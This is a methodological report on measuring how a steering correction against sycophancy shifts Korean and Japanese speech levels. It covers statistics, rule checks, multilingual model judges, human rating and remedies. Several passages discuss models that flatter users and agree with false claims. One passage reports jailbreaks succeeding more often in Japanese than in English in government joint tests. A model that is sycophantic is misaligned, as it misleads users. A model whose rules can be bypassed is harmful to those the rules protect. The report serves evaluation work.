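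Other comparisons in the example need more answers. Showing that the Korean change is larger than the English one takes about 310 answers from each version in each language, because all four rates are uncertain. Detecting the English rise from 2% to 3% by itself would take about 3,800 answers from each version. A small team can't measure a side effect that small, so it should report a range of plausible values instead of "no change".

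Estimating R also requires a large sample. With 180 answers from each version, the 10-point fall in Korean sycophancy has a margin of error of about 10 points. The true fall could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 20 points, so the true R could be anywhere from about half the estimate to many times the estimate. The team should always report the two changes along with their ratio.

The formula assumes independent answers, but answers to the same prompt are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a team that collects four answers per prompt needs 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many answers, or about 440 from 110 prompts. Sentences from the same answer are even less independent, because a model that starts at the intimate level will probably stay there.

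Giving both versions the same prompts helps, because the team can then look only at the prompts where the versions' results differ. Suppose that out of 180 prompts, 17 produced a register error only after the correction and 2 only before it. McNemar's test compares these two counts. If the correction made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

Testing many things at once produces false alarms. Testing for ten side effects in six languages takes 60 tests, and about three would appear significant at the 5% threshold even if nothing had changed. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.00083. Detecting a difference between 4% and 12% then takes about 390 answers instead of 180.

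Ong and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k / 60. It finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that result and all those before it. If the five smallest are 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0024, 0.0040 and 0.03, and the others are larger than 0.05, the procedure flags three results, while Bonferroni would flag only one. A team with little money could also name one main measure in advance, such as Korean speech level, and treat everything else as a lead to follow up.

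### Checking verb endings by rule

A program can check Korean sentence endings quickly and with little compute, and it can do this better than a model judge. Jeong and colleagues compared the two approaches in their study of car assistants, using 251 replies that people had labeled for whether they kept to an assigned speech level. Eight model judges agreed with those labels 69% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 94% when the researchers added a check that split each reply into sentences and rejected the reply if any sentence had an ending from the wrong level.

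The judges did worst on the formal level, where their average agreement with people was 56%. Three of them agreed with people on 39% of these replies, the score a judge would get by accepting everything, since people had accepted 21 of the 54. With the added rule-based check, all three matched people on all 54 replies. If these judges did accept everything, the check was responsible for all 33 correct rejections.

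Those 54 replies were probably easier than what a corrected model might write. The paper lists *-da* as a typical ending for both the formal and intimate levels, so a check based on those lists alone would accept both the formal 틀렸습니다 and the bookish 틀렸다. It would then miss a switch from the first to the second, which a model might well make if it stopped writing as if to a listener. A team should look for the longer ending *-mnida* instead.

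Rules based on endings cause other errors too. 확인 필요 (*hwagin piryo*, "check needed") ends in *yo* like a polite sentence, but it is a noun phrase with no speech level. A reply may also quote a message the user wants to send to a friend, and that message should be informal.

A reply can have the right ending and still sound wrong. Vij and colleagues give a Korean example that begins 당신의 의견을 理解합니다 ("I understand your opinion"). A rule that checks only endings would accept it, because it ends in the formal *-hamnida*. But "understand" is written in Chinese characters, and the word for "you", 당신 (*dangsin*), can sound confrontational or translated when said to a stranger.

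Jeong and colleagues describe their check as a filter for clear errors, because endings can reveal a mismatch but can't confirm that the register is right. They knew which level each reply was supposed to use, but in an ordinary conversation somebody has to decide that from the context. The rules don't transfer to other languages, so Japanese, German and Turkish each need their own.

### Model judges outside English

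Rules alone can't score agreement, certainty and tone, so many teams would use a model as a judge. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu (2025) tested five such judges in 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was worse in low-resource languages, even for judges with multilingual training.

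*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges agreed with one another fairly well on visible features such as refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity, one of the qualities that matter most in a language-by-language audit. Adding more judges therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable vote.

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared LLM judges with 1,536 native Japanese speakers. Each speaker read one Japanese email, either a learner's original or a native writer's rewrite of it, and rated its writer on a five-point scale. The speakers rated learners 1.11 points lower than native writers on fluency, 0.57 lower on status (seeming intelligent, competent or educated) and 0.49 lower on solidarity (seeming approachable, trustworthy or considerate).

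Six models rated the same emails. GPT-5.4's rating gaps were close to people's for fluency (0.95) and status (0.62), but every model understated the solidarity gap, with the closest at 0.38. The researchers suggest that models judge what they can infer from the wording, while people also react to who they think the writer is. A model judge that underestimates how wording affects warmth could also underestimate how much a lost honorific bothers a Japanese reader, although the study didn't vary honorifics.

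A judge might also apply English norms, for instance by treating plain contradiction as honest and indirectness as evasion. The joint tests offer some evidence of this, since Vij and colleagues report that models avoided direct refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, where they would seem impolite. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people identified 152 acceptable refusals, and the judge recognized only 67 of them. It may have missed the others because they lacked a Japanese equivalent of "I can't help with that". But a judge in the same exercise also missed a direct Swahili refusal that opened with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"), so poor command of the language could explain some of the errors.

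The Japanese-specialized model in the email study, PLaMo Prime 2.1, had the solidarity gap closest to the human one, as we would expect if English norms were part of the problem. But another model with extra Japanese training, Swallow 8B, was the only one that didn't rank the three gaps in the expected order, so choosing a local model doesn't guarantee better results.

Before relying on a judge, the team should test it in every language it will score. Few researchers do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource work. Eight never checked the judge against human judgments or known answers, and some others checked it only in English. One paper, for example, used a judge to score conversations in five languages but compared its scores with human ratings only in English.

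The team should also measure what share of the real errors the judge catches, using a sample that contains plenty of them, because a judge can miss errors and still agree with people at a high rate. If 4% of Korean answers contain register errors, a judge that never reports an error agrees with people 96% of the time.

*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a way to make such a sample without human labeling. The method damages a good answer in a known way and shows the judge both versions in both orders. For this audit, the damage could be a single change from 틀렸어요 to 틀렸어 in an answer to a bank customer. A judge that doesn't prefer the polite version can't score register. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tests whether a verdict stays the same when a comparison switches between English and Chinese. That test would be a good check on sycophancy scores but useless for honorifics, which disappear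 in the English version.

### A changed register or a worse one

If a correction moves Korean answers from 틀리셨습니다 to 틀렸어요, a program can count the change in register, but whether the answers are worse depends on the situation. A bank's customers might find the new form too casual, while students using a homework helper might prefer it because the old one sounded stiff.

Only speakers of the language who know the context can judge whether a change in formality does harm. The team should show them the user's message and a description of the setting, then ask separately how formal the answer is, to measure change, and how well that formality suits the situation, to measure harm.

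Raters shouldn't know which version of the model wrote an answer. In the joint tests, they could see which model had produced each answer and how the judge had scored it, and the Japanese team recommended hiding both in future. The Korean team's four reviewers often disagreed, and the same reviewer sometimes gave a different verdict on a second reading. That team suggested using several grades instead of a yes or no. Having at least three raters per answer would show where speakers disagree, and the auditors should recruit raters from different age groups if the model's users vary in age.

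Raters who see the old and new answers side by side can easily spot small differences that users, who see only one answer, may never notice. Orita and colleagues showed each person a single email, which is closer to normal use but takes more raters. A team could use side-by-side comparisons to find the changes and single answers to judge whether they matter.

Tenzer and colleagues had a Japanese coder mark how each email addressed its recipient, whether a request took the writer's or the recipient's point of view ("Could I borrow" or "Could you lend"), and which phrases softened it. The coder also flagged wording that seemed specific to Japanese culture, which a list drawn up in English would have missed. With only one coder, nobody could check whether another speaker would have marked the same things.

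An audit with 180 prompts and three versions of the model produces 540 answers per language. If three raters each spend a minute on every answer, the rating takes only 27 hours of work per language.

### Official multilingual tests

Governments have started to test models in several languages, but they are testing for dangerous content. The main example is an exercise by Vij and colleagues, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part, and the Japanese team dates the work to the months before February 2025.

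One study of two models measured how often answers were acceptable, how often the models refused, and how often the judge's ratings differed from people's. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and the rates were usually slightly lower in other languages than in English. The gaps were larger for jailbreaks, which succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 6.7% of Korean answers.

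The exercise compared languages but not versions of a model, so it couldn't show the effect of a correction. It also didn't score sycophancy, length or honorifics. It presents its findings as indicative because most languages had a single run and few raters. Its procedure would still suit an audit of side effects well, since native speakers scored answers to the same prompts in ten languages.

The same network of institutes later tested AI agents. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its account, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, in July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has similar priorities. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and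 Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers weapons and cyberattacks, and warns that dialect, transliteration and mixing languages can all change a model's behavior.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued general advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample and considering whether a test has enough items to detect a difference. But it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as tests of sycophancy and register.

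### Remedies and their costs

If an audit finds a harmful side effect in Korean, the developer has several options besides abandoning the correction.

| Remedy | Main cost | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A dose for each language | Calibrating every language and detecting which one the user writes | Dose effects by language, but not on honorifics |
| A vector for each language | New contrast pairs in every language | Refusal, assistant persona and tool use |
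| Contrast pairs with equal politeness | Native writers to match the pairs | Apparently nothing on honorifics |
| Multilingual training data | New examples and another round of training | Reductions in sycophancy, without measuring register |

A separate dose for Korean is the easiest fix to try, but it may only trade register errors for sycophancy. If both change in proportion to the dose, R stays at 0.8 at any dose. A lower dose helps more if verb endings switch at a threshold dose and sycophancy falls before the dose reaches it.

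The best steering strength can also depend on the task. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), steering helped most at a strength of about 0.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the average benefit kept growing up to 1.0, the highest strength tried, though in Chinese it peaked at 0.9. A strength chosen for Korean by testing factual questions might therefore be wrong for personal advice.

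A vector built in the test language can work better than an English one, as Bonás and colleagues found for unsafe tool use in Llama. Building one requires dozens to hundreds of new pairs per language, and it fails where the model barely recognizes the behavior, as Ivanova found with refusal in Bashkir and Tajik. The vectors also differ in length. Laurent and colleagues found that sentiment vectors were longer in languages with more training text, and the Chinese vector was the longest in two of their three models. A developer should therefore rescale the vectors before applying them, because using α = 1 for all of them makes the correction stronger in some languages than in others.

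A Korean vector could even make the side effect worse if the flattering answers use more honorifics than the candid ones. Writing both answers in each pair at the same speech level avoids this. For the user who thinks the Berlin Wall fell in 1987, the sycophantic answer could be 맞아요 ("that's right") and the candid one 틀렸어요 ("that's wrong"), which have the same polite ending. English pairs can match courtesy and length instead. This requires little beyond a native writer's time, so it is a sensible first remedy. The side effect may remain, though, because Ong and colleagues found that a vector can change behaviors it barely resembles.

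Training on several languages gives the developer the most control over the wording, because the examples can show candid answers at the right speech level for each user. Ranaldi and Pucci trained against sycophancy in several languages, but didn't check forms of address. Kou and colleagues came closest to testing the teaching of register, in their work on English dialects, but met only some of their goals. Training is also the most expensive remedy and the hardest to undo, and can have its own side effects.

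The second audit needs new prompts, whichever remedy the developer chooses, because the dose or vector that did best on the first set probably did so partly by luck and will do somewhat worse on the next.
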